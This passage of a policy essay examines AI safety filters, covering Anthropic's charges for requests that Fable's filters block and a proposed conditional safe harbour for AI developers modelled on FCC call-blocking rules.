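Commercial pressure works in the other direction. Blocked users can try a competitor, and biologists have plenty of choice because models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. Jokes about Fable's biology filter probably hurt sales too. Anthropic narrowed that filter in August and its cybersecurity filter in September, and customers' complaints probably contributed to those decisions.

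Market pressure won't necessarily balance official pressure. It probably comes mostly from large customers, and it barely reflects the interests of people who might be hurt in an attack, because most of them aren't customers. A developer that responded only to the market might loosen its filters too far, especially if its rivals had already done so.

### Charging for blocked requests

As of autumn 2026, when Fable's filters block a request before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges for it if the block falls under biology, frontier AI development, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). If the user has turned on fallback, a weaker model answers instead, which costs extra, though Anthropic gives a credit for part of the added processing. If the filters stop an answer partway through, the user pays for the text processed up to that point, whatever the subject.

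Anthropic says the charge for blocked requests is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", and this makes some sense. If a blocked request costs two cents, an attacker who sends 50,000 rewordings pays $1,000, while a student blocked once by mistake pays two cents. Distillation takes many requests, so the charge may deter it reasonably well. It would do little to deter a well-funded group that wanted help with a weapon.

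Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. That is better than charging for every block, but if harmful requests are very rare, most of the people who pay will still be harmless. The company also earns a little from some of its mistakes. Carriers can't charge callers for investigating a wrongful block, and if they want the shield, they can't add a separate charge for blocking to customers' bills. Anthropic could keep most of the deterrent and remove the unfairness by refunding the charge whenever it agrees that a block was wrong.

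### A conditional safe harbour for AI filters

The telephone safe harbour protects carriers from liability for false blocks. AI developers already face almost no such liability, so the same protection would give them no reason to change. A safe harbour for AI would instead have to protect them from penalties for missed harm, which they would value much more. A government could offer this protection on condition that developers also keep false blocks low, and the conditions could follow the telephone rules fairly closely.

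| Condition for carriers | Possible condition for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Reasonable analytics | A filter that reaches a set catch rate in outside tests, within a limit on false blocks |
| Caller ID authentication where available | Looser filters for verified users, without treating a lack of verification as a sign of bad intent |
| Customers can opt out | Verified access for people who need it, because users can't be free to turn off a weapons filter |
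| Even treatment of callers and competitors | No filters that mainly hold back rivals |
| No separate charge | Refunds for requests blocked by mistake |
| Free complaints process | Open notice of every block, and a free appeal with a deadline |
| Blocking stops once the carrier knows the calls are probably lawful | Prompt correction of known false blocks, and prompt repair of reported weaknesses |

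The developer would also have to publish audited error rates. The fourth condition could be awkward for Anthropic, because its filter for frontier AI development restricts the kind of work its competitors do. Anthropic would have to show that the filter prevents serious harm.

Carriers mostly judge their own compliance, though the FCC expects them to be able to show, if asked, how they decided on a block. This arrangement is too weak for AI, where a missed harm could be catastrophic. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test how well filters resist attack. It has already tested Fable's new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. A separate auditor should probably measure false blocks, since a government body that would be blamed for a missed attack has little reason to object to an overly strict filter.

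The most serious objection is that the shield would cover the wrong error. A carrier's shield applies to a missed call, which usually does little harm, while an AI developer's would apply to a missed request that might help to kill thousands of people, and the victims could be left without compensation. Developers might also do just enough to pass the official tests, even as attackers found new methods. The FCC saw a similar danger in 2025, when it refused to shield carriers from all liability for leaving numbers off their do-not-originate lists, saying this would make the duty to block those numbers "toothless".

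Supporters could reply that the threat of damages does little to prevent the worst disasters, because no company could pay for them, but that is an argument for insurance or stricter rules as much as for a shield. A narrower shield would answer the objection better by protecting a developer only from government penalties for isolated misses. Victims could still sue, and the protection would end if the developer ignored a known weakness. The FCC already treats originating carriers similarly. It doesn't "expect perfection" from them, but it can cut them off if they fail to act after a warning.
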